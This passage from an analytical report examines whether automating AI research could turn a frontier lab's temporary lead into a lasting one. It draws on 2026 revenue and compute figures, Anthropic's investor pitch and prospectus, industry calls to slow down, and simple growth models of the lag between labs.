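Birch's threefold advantage could grow, because a more capable model brings in revenue, which attracts investors. The revenue and investment pay for chips, which Birch can use to build an even more capable model. The writer Benjamin Todd says in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue "keeps the flywheel going".

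Todd added up the revenue of the frontier companies, leaving out Google's Gemini because its revenue is hard to separate from the rest of Google's. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, and by spring 2026 Anthropic had caught up.

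A lab's revenue seems to respond quickly to how good its models are compared with its rivals'. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half of the year. Even so, Nolan (2026) describes a slowdown in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document Anthropic had to file before selling shares to the public, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the quarter's growth at about 45%. He links the slowdown to a period when people disliked several Claude models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions claims that customers simply use less AI in the summer.

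Much of this revenue goes into compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), that expense was 55% of Anthropic's $16.286 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026.

Turning money into working chips takes time, and labs sign contracts years ahead. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the lowest figure for Anthropic's commitments and reports that the company also plans its own data centres. Mowshowitz puts the commitments at about $800 billion, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts them at $895.4 billion, using an amended filing. Even the lowest figure equals more than eight years of Anthropic's revenue at the third quarter's rate.

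A lab that cannot wait for compute has to pay more to get it quickly. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but a loss in the third. Rijo attributes the loss to $5 billion of compute that the company obtained on a short-term basis.

Rising compute prices would further favour the richest labs. Todd says the cost of renting a given amount of compute used to fall by about 30% a year but rose by 30% in the four months before he wrote. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, rented for about $2 an hour. He estimates that it can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. He thinks the chip's rental price could rise towards the wage of an American office worker, roughly $50 an hour, if AI came to match one. A lab on a fixed budget would then have to run fewer automated researchers, while a lab with fast-growing revenue could keep adding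 them.

However, chips are sometimes unavailable at any price. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. They also cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. If one lab's capacity grows faster than that, the capacity of others must grow more slowly.

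Large labs may gain more capability from their compute than the square root suggests. Cunningham and colleagues point to estimates that algorithmic efficiency in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, has improved about 2.5-fold a year for the biggest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. They illustrate the possible effect with an extreme model in which algorithms help only up to the amount of training compute a lab has. Capability in this model is compute multiplied by either the algorithm rating or compute, whichever is smaller. If Alder's algorithms rate 100 but its compute only 10, its capability is 10 × 10 = 100. If Birch rates 30 on both, its capability is 30 × 30 = 900, despite its much worse algorithms.

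In that extreme case, even brilliant research doesn't help a lab that can't afford a large training run. But Cunningham and colleagues add that labs may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building large models. A lab short of chips would have good reason to look for methods that need fewer.

### The loop in economists' models

Cunningham and colleagues' basic model holds compute fixed, so it leaves all of this out. A fuller version lets economic output pay for more compute and data. Output can mean a country's GDP or a single AI company's revenue. They consider it self-evident that this loop already operates within companies. A single company can buy more chips without raising their price much, but this is less true of the whole industry.

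In the fuller version, a better model leads to further progress in three ways. It can help find better algorithms, as in the basic version. It can also earn money that buys training compute and data, which improve the next model even without new discoveries. Finally, the money can buy chips to run experiments and automated researchers, which help find better algorithms.

The strength of each channel is a product of elasticities. The invented example in the first section had a direct elasticity of 0.3, an effect of efficiency on capability of 0.5, and an effect of capability on research of 0.8. In the fuller version, Cunningham and colleagues divide the strength of any channel that runs through algorithms by one minus the direct elasticity, here 0.7. The algorithm channel therefore has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.57. Because this is below 1, progress would slow down if it were the only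 channel.

Suppose also that a 1% more capable model raises revenue by 0.6%, 1% more training compute raises capability by 0.5%, and 1% more research compute raises the rate of discovery by 0.4%. Leaving data aside, the training channel is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the research-compute channel is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.17. Together with the third channel, they add up to 1.04, just above the threshold of one at which acceleration sustains itself.

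Both of the added channels depend on how much a lab's revenue rises when its models improve. This can differ between two labs with identical models, because one has more customers or persuades investors more easily, and that lab can buy more chips after the same improvement. This is the best theoretical argument for expecting the richest lab to gain most, but nobody has measured the quantities it depends on. The fuller model needs five more elasticities than the basic one, and it assumes that investment in compute and data rises by 1% for every 1% rise in output. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the algorithmic one, so a lab with a strong algorithmic loop might pull ahead before a richer rival could turn its money into data centres.

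*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a whole economy in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, a point at which growth in the model becomes unlimited. Bottlenecks do not prevent this as long as automation spreads across tasks fast enough.

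This model describes sectors, not competing companies, so it is better evidence that money strengthens the feedback loop than that the richest lab collects the gains. The same is true of the odds in *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from Davidson's research group, Forethought. The paper gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with about 65% for a loop in which AI improves chip technology and about 80% for one in which AI helps expand chip production. The loops that need physical investment are more likely to keep going, which suggests that money will matter. But a chipmaker with better or cheaper chips can sell them to every lab. Google designs its own chips, so it is better placed than most to keep such gains to itself.

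### How labs divide their compute

In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) reports that less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. That is under $3 billion, or less than 19 cents for every dollar of revenue. Most of the bill was for research and development, so customers were paying for a great deal of research compute as well as their own usage.

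The best public breakdown for OpenAI is older. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute for the final training runs of models it released. The other 90% went to experiments, meaning training that did not directly produce a released model. Similar estimates exist for Chinese companies.

Automated researchers have since become a much larger part of the total. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), a launch announcement from July, reports the hundredfold growth that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Over six months, the share of research compute that OpenAI uses to run its models as coding assistants for its own staff grew by that factor. A share can't exceed 100%, so it started at 1% or less, and might have risen from 0.1% to 10% or from 0.5% to 50%. Over the same period, the company's internal use of AI agents, measured by the amount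 of text they process, grew about 22-fold. OpenAI adds that neither figure measures research progress by itself.

The share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers affects how much a lab gains from a better model. Cunningham and colleagues show that if labs spend their money where it is most productive, each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raises research effort by that share multiplied by a number they put at roughly 0.15 to 0.3. If the share is 10%, one extra point raises research effort by 1.5% to 3%.

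Reports from Anthropic's engineers, which Cunningham and colleagues think are too high, imply 9% per point. By this formula, Anthropic would be spending 30% to 60% of its research budget on running automated researchers. Either it is, or the engineers overestimate, or the multiplier is too low. The multiplier is based on work from 2023 and may well be out of date. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this share at any lab, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, or whether Google, Meta or Elon Musk's xAI runs more automated researchers than Anthropic and OpenAI do.

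### Where the loop can break

A large budget does not guarantee a good model. In early 2026, FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranked five labs on access to compute. Google, which has its own chips and does not need to rent, came first, followed by xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. But on model quality, Anthropic ranked first and Meta last. Despite its huge stock of chips, Meta ranked last because its Llama 4 model was "a bust".

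FutureSearch, which contributed to the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*, also ranked the labs on data, talent and research automation. Google had the best average, but FutureSearch predicted that Anthropic would lead at the end of 2026. It thought the race would depend mainly on who built the best feedback loop in research, and that a shortage of compute would not slow Anthropic much. In July, OpenAI compared its new GPT-5.6 Sol with other models. In that comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was still a point ahead on a broad index of intelligence, but Sol led on several other tests and was cheaper to run.

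Anthropic did not stay short of compute, however, and by the end of October it had signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth. Its good models seem to have attracted the money that paid for the chips. That fits the loop, but it counts somewhat against the view that the richest lab at the start will win.

Better models can also partly make up for a shortage of chips. OpenAI describes a world in which demand for its models grows faster than its capacity to serve them, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made its own serving systems more efficient in several ways without human help. More efficient serving frees chips for research, and the lab with the most capable model gets this kind of gain.

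Labs also rent chips from their competitors. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists Anthropic's agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and five from Google and the chipmaker Broadcom. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Anthropic also rents chips in two of SpaceX's data centres, Colossus 1 and 2. According to PitchBook (2026), the landlord there is SpaceX's xAI division, "a direct competitor". Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, and PitchBook estimates that moving the work elsewhere in an emergency would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

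Renting weakens the argument that whoever owns the most chips will win, because a lab with a better model can earn more from a chip than the chip's owner can, and so can pay enough to rent it. Renting also gives the owner a share of the lab's success and a way to hurt the lab. An owner that came to see the race as winner-take-all might decide the rent was no longer worth it and stop renting to the lab.

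Another objection is that, according to Cunningham and colleagues, investors' expectations, more than current revenue, finance most of the labs' budgets. They suggest measuring how much a lab's whole budget grows when its models improve, whether the extra money comes from sales or from investors. Fiegerman (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*, reports a funding round worth four times Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year. Investors who are excited enough can let a lab with little revenue buy a great many chips, but if they lose faith, a lab's budget can shrink while its models are still improving.

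Anthropic is a partial exception so far. According to Mowshowitz, it has raised $141 billion, still has $131 billion of it, and had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue has paid for most of what it has done. But its cash would cover only about 15% of the commitments that Rijo reports, so its future compute depends on revenue it has not yet earned. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers can leave at any time while its obligations stay the same. After a weak model or two, the loop could reverse, with customers leaving, revenue falling, and chip bills using up money meant for research.

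Raising more money became harder in autumn 2026, when shares tied to AI fell sharply. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, sets out a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. That would raise between $56 billion and $62.5 billion before costs, which by Rijo's count is less than a tenth of what the company has promised to spend. Nervous markets do not affect every lab equally, because OpenAI and Anthropic depend on investors for much of their expansion, while Google and Meta can fall back on their advertising income, at least for a time. After a long slump, the best-funded labs could therefore be those owned by companies that were already rich before they built AI models.

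## What labs have told investors and governments about being first

A lab that wants tens of billions of dollars from investors has to explain why being ahead will be profitable. It also has to deal with governments, which can protect its lead or restrict its work. Labs' claims about being first depend a good deal on the audience.

### Anthropic's 2023 pitch

In April 2023, the news site TechCrunch published parts of a slide deck that Anthropic had prepared for investors, from whom it hoped to raise as much as $5 billion. Anthropic planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the strongest AI of the day, and wrote that such models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". It also believed that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". A cycle is one round of building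 a new generation of models.

This prediction doesn't include a reason for the gap. The leaders might widen their lead because their models do the research, because revenue from their customers pays for more chips, or because nobody else can afford to enter.

A company that is raising money gains a lot if investors believe such a prediction. Suppose a lab will be worth $1,000 billion if rivals can't catch the leaders and $100 billion if they can. An investor who gives the first outcome a 10% chance should value the lab at 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 100 = $190 billion. If a good presentation raises the investor's estimate to 30%, the value rises to $370 billion, even though the lab's models haven't changed. This incentive makes the slides weak evidence on their own, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic exaggerated, because a founder who sincerely believed in a lasting lead would say the same thing.

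Anthropic spoke differently to other audiences that year. In March, it wrote in a public essay on its approach to safety that it generally did not publish research on making AI more capable, because it did not want to speed the field up. In July, Amodei advised a Senate subcommittee to secure the supply of AI chips so that the United States would keep its lead. He was talking about a country's lead, whereas Anthropic talked to investors about a company's lead. Both leads could be real, but the United States could also stay ahead while several American labs caught up with one another every few months.

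### How the prediction has fared

The "subsequent cycles" begin in 2027, so part of the prediction is still untested. Whether the prediction has held so far depends on what Anthropic meant by "anyone".

The prediction already looks doubtful if it meant that no other lab could catch the one with the best model, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each held first place on leading rankings at some point in 2026. *Anthropic*, a June note by Rolfes (2026) for the research firm PitchBook, puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to 12 months. At that rate, only 6% to 25% of a lead would remain after two years. The estimate gives no sign that leads had begun to compound, though a half-life from past years can't rule out that one will later.

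Anthropic may have meant only that newcomers would never catch the leading group. Events so far fit that reading better, since Meta and xAI both have huge numbers of chips and still haven't joined the group.

The slides also show that Anthropic was behind when it made this prediction. It estimated that its next model would need on the order of 10²⁵ calculations to train. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, which was on sale before the slides leaked, took about twice that. Anthropic then caught up with OpenAI, so catching up was still possible after 2023, but it was very expensive. Anthropic has raised $141 billion, about 28 times what it was seeking in 2023, and its compute bill for the first half of 2026 alone was about nine times the $1 billion it had planned to spend on the new model.

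The prediction fails if a company outside the three leaders matches their newest models on a broad range of tests by, say, the end of 2028. Matching their 2026 models wouldn't count, because the leaders will have newer ones by then. A lab that overtook the leaders in one field, such as coding or video, would be a partial exception.

If no outsider catches up, the prediction will have come true, but that won't show that automated research was the reason, because the cost of entry could explain it just as well. Telling the two apart would require looking at a company that has the money and chips but started late. If that company kept falling further behind for several cycles, automated research would be the more likely cause.

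### Dates for an automated researcher

OpenAI has given investors and the public target dates rather than predictions about its rivals. On 28 October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of having an automated research "intern" by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of chips, and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said that "we may totally fail at this goal" and that OpenAI was sharing it because the public had an interest in knowing. Investors also had reason to listen, because on the same day OpenAI completed a restructuring, which made it easier to raise money.

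Altman didn't give a test that outsiders could use to decide whether OpenAI had met either goal. An intern and a researcher differ in how much supervision they need, and only the lab can see how much supervision its models get.

Amodei gave a similar estimate in a January 2026 essay, where he wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation on its own, which means 2027 or early 2028. If both companies' estimates are right, they will automate their research within about a year of each other. A permanent lead would then require one of them to gain a decisive advantage in that year. *AI 2027* imagines a speed-up large enough for that, but neither company has promised investors a speed-up that large.

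Some start-ups have made self-improving AI their whole purpose. The Financial Times reported in April 2026 that Recursive Superintelligence, led by the AI researcher Richard Socher, had raised at least $500 million at a valuation of about $4 billion. Ricursive Intelligence, a separate company, raised $300 million in January 2026, also at a valuation of $4 billion. Its founders want to use AI to design better chips, then use those chips to train better AI.

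Investors in these companies are betting against Anthropic's 2023 prediction, or at least against the version in which newcomers can't catch up. They may expect a good enough method to make up for a late start. But the sums are small by the standards of the frontier labs. At the rate Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026, $500 million would pay for about ten days of its compute. A start-up with that budget has to find a much cheaper way to do research or raise a great deal more, and raising more will probably require the kind of promise Anthropic made in 2023.

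### What Anthropic's prospectus says

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic sent a confidential draft of its S-1, the prospectus for its share sale, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*, in which it wrote that AI able to develop its own successor was not inevitable but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Fortune (2026) noted that a company worth almost $1 trillion was preparing to go public while urging an industrywide pause in AI development.

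Anthropic's full prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), became public on 26 October. Its risk section has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that one of the risks is that the company's own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz, however, thought the prospectus mentioned such dangers only briefly and played them down to make Anthropic sound as much as possible like a normal company.

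Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", the company's phrase for models that build and train their own successors, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Anthropic was much more confident in 2023, when it wrote as if the best models of 2025 and 2026 would decide the competition. In October 2026, when it had some of the best models in the world, it told investors that it could still lose.

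Anthropic said more about automated research in an amendment of 2 November. Its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, reports that the company expected it might imminently reach this threshold, based on its internal estimates for future models, although no current model had crossed it. In another amendment on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, again citing its expectations for future models, and also its overall rate of progress.

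Anthropic also admitted in the November text that it had previously failed to notice a large increase in its own research speed in time, and that this could happen again, according to the translated passages in 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report. A lab that can miss its own acceleration can hardly be sure how its speed compares with that of a rival whose internal data it has never seen. Investors should therefore treat any lab's claim about the size of its lead as a guess.

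Anthropic also told investors that it does not expect Claude to be able to design and build successive generations of frontier models safely without meaningful human supervision. This is awkward for its business plan, because if Anthropic must automate AI research to keep up, and can do so safely only with people checking the work, a rival that checks less might move faster. The company could answer that well-supervised models make fewer expensive mistakes, or that supervision takes little time. That time would help decide the race, and reviewing code written by Claude was already a bottleneck in the summer.

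OpenAI had also filed a confidential draft by June, according to Rolfes, but outsiders can't read it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) expected OpenAI to publish its prospectus before Anthropic set a price, so that investors could compare the two companies. The nearest equivalent from OpenAI is its March 2025 advice to the US government on the White House's plan for AI. OpenAI wrote that America was ahead but that DeepSeek's success showed the lead was "not wide and is narrowing". It was asking for help with data centres, copyright and export rules, which would be harder to justify if the lead were unassailable.

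### What the law punishes

Anthropic ran little legal risk with its 2023 prediction. Rule 10b-5, the general US ban on securities fraud, covers private fundraising as well as public share sales. But an investor who sues under it has to prove that the company deceived people knowingly or recklessly, and that the deception caused a loss. A forecast that begins "we believe" is hard to attack on those grounds, because a sincere forecast isn't fraudulent just because it turns out to be wrong.

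The rules for a prospectus are much stricter. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the document contains a false statement about something important or leaves out a fact readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. They can recover their losses up to the offering price, so if Anthropic raised the $56 billion to $62.5 billion it planned in November, that sum would be the theoretical limit for those shares. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show that they took reasonable care. Anyone who deliberately includes a false statement can go to prison for up to five years.

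The SEC does not vouch for any of these claims when it reviews a prospectus. Anthropic states on the cover of its prospectus that no regulator has approved the shares or judged whether the document is accurate, and that saying otherwise is a crime.

Even in a prospectus, a company is far more likely to be punished for a false fact than for a bad forecast. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an opinion is not a false statement just because it proves wrong. It can still mislead if the company doesn't hold it or hides facts that undercut it. So Anthropic could have repeated its 2023 prediction in 2026 if it still believed the prediction and disclosed the evidence against it, which by then included its own poor third quarter.

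The law also pushes companies the other way. Specific warnings help a company defend itself in court, and a missing warning can be grounds for a lawsuit, so lawyers list nearly everything that could go wrong. Anthropic's statement that it could lose to its rivals is therefore not a forecast that it will. The slides probably overstate how safe a lead would be, and the prospectus probably overstates how fragile it is. The factual admissions are better evidence than either claim, especially the one about the unnoticed speed-up, because a company has little reason to invent a failure of its own monitoring.

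An AI company's warning about how powerful its next model will be can also advertise the product, unlike an oil company's warning about spills. 凤凰网 notes that sceptics may see the passage on self-improving AI as promotion, since a prospectus has to sell shares as well as disclose risks.

### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, six weeks before the prospectus became public, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026). He had become convinced partly because AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that leaders of other large AI companies, including Altman and Elon Musk, soon joined the call.

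In the same weeks as Amodei's essay, Anthropic was preparing to present itself to investors as having enormous room to grow. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) discusses the essay alongside Anthropic's claim that its potential market is worth $30 trillion, about a quarter of the world's annual output. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

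A slowdown can help the leading lab, depending on who slows down. In the earlier example, Alder has 130 points and Birch has 100, and each gains five points a month. If only Alder slows to one point a month, Birch closes the gap by four points a month and catches up in seven and a half months. If both slow to one point a month, the gap stays at 30 points, but Birch falls further behind in time because it must now cover slowly the ground that Alder covered quickly. After a year, its lag has grown from six months to more than fifteen. A rule that slowed every lab this way would therefore lengthen the leader's lead in time without reducing its capability advantage.

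The result changes if the rule limits only how fast the frontier moves and leaves followers free to catch up. Birch then keeps gaining five points a month, and the rule has the same effect as a slowdown by Alder alone. That may be one reason the heads of rival companies liked the idea, although they may simply share Amodei's worries.

Anthropic has been fairly consistent that it will not slow down alone. In June it asked for a pause on the condition that other frontier labs also stopped. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic would take in outside evaluators by itself, but the rest of the plan has to apply to the whole industry. This fits a company that thinks a lead is valuable and easy to lose. It would be strange if Anthropic still believed rivals could not catch up, since it could then slow down for a while and keep its place.

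Anthropic's structure would allow it to make some sacrifices for safety. It is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh the interests of shareholders against those of the people its work affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company will choose most of the board, and a special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders could not easily force the company to move faster. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks Anthropic played down to investors how much it would be willing to sacrifice for safety.

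Amodei has also told governments that time is short. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He adds that AI now writes most of the code at "major AI companies", in the plural. In November he followed up with principles for legislation and a list of steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. A law that binds every developer is worth having only if several developers remain. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that how companies build AI matters enormously in a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". In his January 2025 essay, he had at least entertained the idea that a temporary lead could become durable.

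## When a small lead grows and when it shrinks

People who say that a temporary lead could become a lasting one rarely explain how. Economists and AI researchers have used small mathematical models to try to work out when this could happen. Nobody has measured most of the quantities in these models, so the models can't predict how long one lab will stay ahead of another. But they can show which assumptions make a lead grow, and whether it grows in capability, time or both.

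### Why the threshold is one

According to Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration sustains itself when two effects add up to more than one. Why is the threshold one?

Let A be a lab's algorithmic efficiency. Each month, the lab's research increases A by an amount that depends on its researchers, its chips, and A itself. The total elasticity, E, is the percentage by which that amount rises when A is 1% higher and the researchers and chips stay the same.

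The growth rate is the addition divided by A. When efficiency, A, rises by 1%, the addition rises by E percent, so the growth rate changes by about E − 1 percent. The growth rate goes up by about 0.5% if E is 1.5, stays the same if E is 1, and goes down by about 0.5% if E is 0.5. Progress therefore keeps getting faster only if E is above 1.

E is the sum of the two effects described in the first section:

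E = (direct effect of efficiency on discoveries) + (effect of capability on discoveries) × (effect of efficiency on capability)

The direct effect can help or hurt, because past discoveries give researchers more to build on but also use up the easy ideas. The last two effects multiply because the change in capability causes the change in research.

The condition describes a lab that adds no staff or chips, but real labs have been adding both. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year, and they estimate that research effort has too. Efficiency could therefore have kept tripling each year with E well below 1, as long as labs kept adding staff and chips. They roughly estimate that the feedback is still too weak to meet the condition.

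### Two labs on the same path

Suppose that Alder and Birch, the labs from the earlier examples, follow the same law. They have the same researchers and chips, neither adds any, and neither learns from the other. Each starts with an efficiency of 1 and a growth rate that, if constant, would triple its efficiency in a year. Alder starts in January and Birch in July.

If E is constant, a lab's efficiency t years after it starts is

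A(t) = [1 + (1 − E) × ln 3 × t]^(1/(1 − E))

where ln 3, about 1.0986, is the starting growth rate. If E is exactly 1, the formula becomes A(t) = 3^t.

Take an E of 1.5. In July, Alder has been going for half a year, so its efficiency is (1 − 0.5 × 1.0986 × 0.5)^(−2) = 0.725^(−2) = 1.90. Birch's is 1. A year later, Alder has been going for a year and a half and has reached 0.176^(−2) = 32.3, while Birch has reached 0.451^(−2) = 4.9. Alder was 1.90 times as efficient as Birch and is now about 6.6 times as efficient. The same calculation for other values of E gives:

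| E | Alder in July (Birch = 1) | Alder a year later | Birch a year later | Ratio in July | Ratio a year later | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 3.33 | 2.40 | 1.62 | 1.39 | 6 months |
| 1 | 1.73 | 5.20 | 3.00 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 6 months |
| 1.5 | 1.90 | 32.3 | 4.92 | 1.90 | 6.6 | 6 months |

A ratio of 6.6 means that Birch needs 6.6 times as much training compute as Alder to build an equally good model. A rich follower might be able to afford that for a while. If both labs train with the same compute, Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of how capability responds to efficiency implies a gap on Epoch AI's capability index of 6.5 times the natural logarithm of the ratio. With an E of 1.5, Alder's advantage grows over the year from about 4 points to about 12, which is three quarters of the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. With an E of 0.5, it shrinks from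 about 3 points to 2.

The lag is six months in every row, and would be for any other value of E. A lab's speed in this example depends only on its efficiency, so Birch moves exactly as fast at each level as Alder did there and stays six months behind. If Alder stopped, Birch would need six months to catch up, whether Alder was 1.4 or 6.6 times as efficient.

In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, argued that even if AI took several years to transform the world, a project with a lead of between a few months and three years might be able to dominate everyone else. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused leads in secret ideas with leads in time. He compares them using two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. The car that entered three seconds earlier keeps getting further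 ahead in distance, but it stays three seconds ahead.

With an E of 1.5, the formula reaches infinity about 22 months after a lab starts. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case. By the formula, Alder would get there six months before Birch, but in practice something would run short first and lower E. Cunningham and colleagues call a burst that ends this way a growth spurt, and one of their examples is AI that can improve only part of the work.

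Suppose that training has two steps, each using half the compute, and that AI can improve only the second. If AI makes the second step ten times as efficient, the whole run needs 55% as much compute, a 1.8-fold gain in overall efficiency. Even if the second step needed no compute, overall efficiency would only double. Alder's advantage would be large for some months and then disappear as Birch reached the same limit.

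Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to national economies. If two countries grow at the same exponential rate, and one economy is eight times as large as the other, it stays eight times as large. If growth gets faster as an economy gets bigger, the larger one pulls away. In Forethought's formula, which corresponds to an E of 2, a country that starts out twice as large as another is three times as large by the time its own output has doubled. Forethought finds one objection fairly convincing, that countries behind the leader can copy its technology.

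### What changes the lag

The lag stayed the same in the example because Birch had exactly what Alder had at the same stage. It grows if Alder has a lasting advantage. Suppose that Alder's extra researchers and chips let it make discoveries 20% faster than Birch would at the same level of efficiency. Birch then needs 12 months to cover the ground that Alder covers in ten. Whatever E is, the lag grows by two months for every ten months that pass at Alder, so after two and a half years it has grown from six months to a year.

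This weakens the argument that the feedback loop alone makes a lead permanent. To stay ahead, the leader needs something the follower will still lack when it reaches the same level, such as more chips or a better way of using its models in research.

Growing compute helps the follower. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan shows that a lab that starts late can retrace the leader's path with a smaller share of its compute, because it has more compute than the leader had at the same stage. If a lab's compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a lab a year behind would have to spend only an eighth of its compute on research to match the pace that the leader kept with half.

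If the follower spends the same share as the leader, it catches up. Suppose Alder and Birch have equal research compute on every date, and, as Gan assumes, research speed rises as the square root of compute. Research speed at a given level of capability then doubles every year. If Birch reaches some level six months after Alder, its lag at the level that Alder reaches t months later is

12 × log₂(1 + 0.414 / 2^(t/12)) months.

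After a year the lag is 3.3 months, and after two years it is 1.7. The formula doesn't include how much AI speeds up research, because a model of a given capability helps both labs equally. Alder's lead in capability could still grow if AI speeds up research so much that labs soon make more progress in 3.3 months than they used to make in six.

Public research has a similar effect. Kokotajlo supposes that only 10% of the leading project's new ideas come from inside it and the other 90% are available to everyone. This is as if 90% of the first car's acceleration came from a strong wind blowing on both cars. The distance between them grows a little, but the first car's lead in seconds shrinks a lot.

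A lead in secret ideas gets shorter as the field speeds up. If a lab has 100 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals find 100 ideas a year, it is a year ahead. If the rivals speed up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 ideas put it about five weeks ahead. Kokotajlo concluded that leads shorten automatically when general progress accelerates. But he still thought a single company would probably have a long enough lead for a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start.

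If a lab's own private models drive the acceleration, the lag holds steady and the capability gap may widen, but if the acceleration comes from cheaper chips or shared ideas, the lag shrinks.

A six-month lag between the United States and China is realistic. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's capability index, with a range of four to 14 months. The leading American labs are closer together, and they traded first place among themselves in 2026.

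### Copying from the leader

So far Birch has learned nothing directly from Alder. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds copying in a simple way:

follower's progress each month = its own research + a fixed share of the capability gap

The paper is about how long two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause AI development, so the leader and the follower are countries. Gan measures capability on a scale that runs from AI able to automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This report labels those two points 0 and 100. At full speed, the leader needs 18 months to go from 0 to 100.

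The follower starts six months behind, a gap of 5.85 points. It copies 10.6% of the gap each month, so in the first month it gains 0.106 × 5.85 = 0.62 points from copying and 0.14 points from its own research. Copying therefore supplies a little over 81% of its initial progress. The follower does very little research of its own in this calibration. At the same capability and on the same date, it would move at only 13% of the leader's speed, the speed the leader could reach with 1.7% of its own compute.

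If the leader stops, this follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its lag. The example of Alder and Birch shows why. Alder has 130 points and Birch has 100, and Birch gains five points a month. Suppose that one of those points comes from its own research and four from copying, so that it copies 4/30, or 13.3%, of the gap each month. When Alder stops, Birch first gains five points a month. Once the gap is down to 15 points, it gains three a month, and at three points it gains only 1.4. There is less and less left to copy. Gan's formula for the catch-up time is

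ln(1 + copying / own research) / share copied each month

which gives ln(1 + 4/1) / 0.133 = 12 months. If Birch had made all five points a month by its own research, it would have caught up in six.

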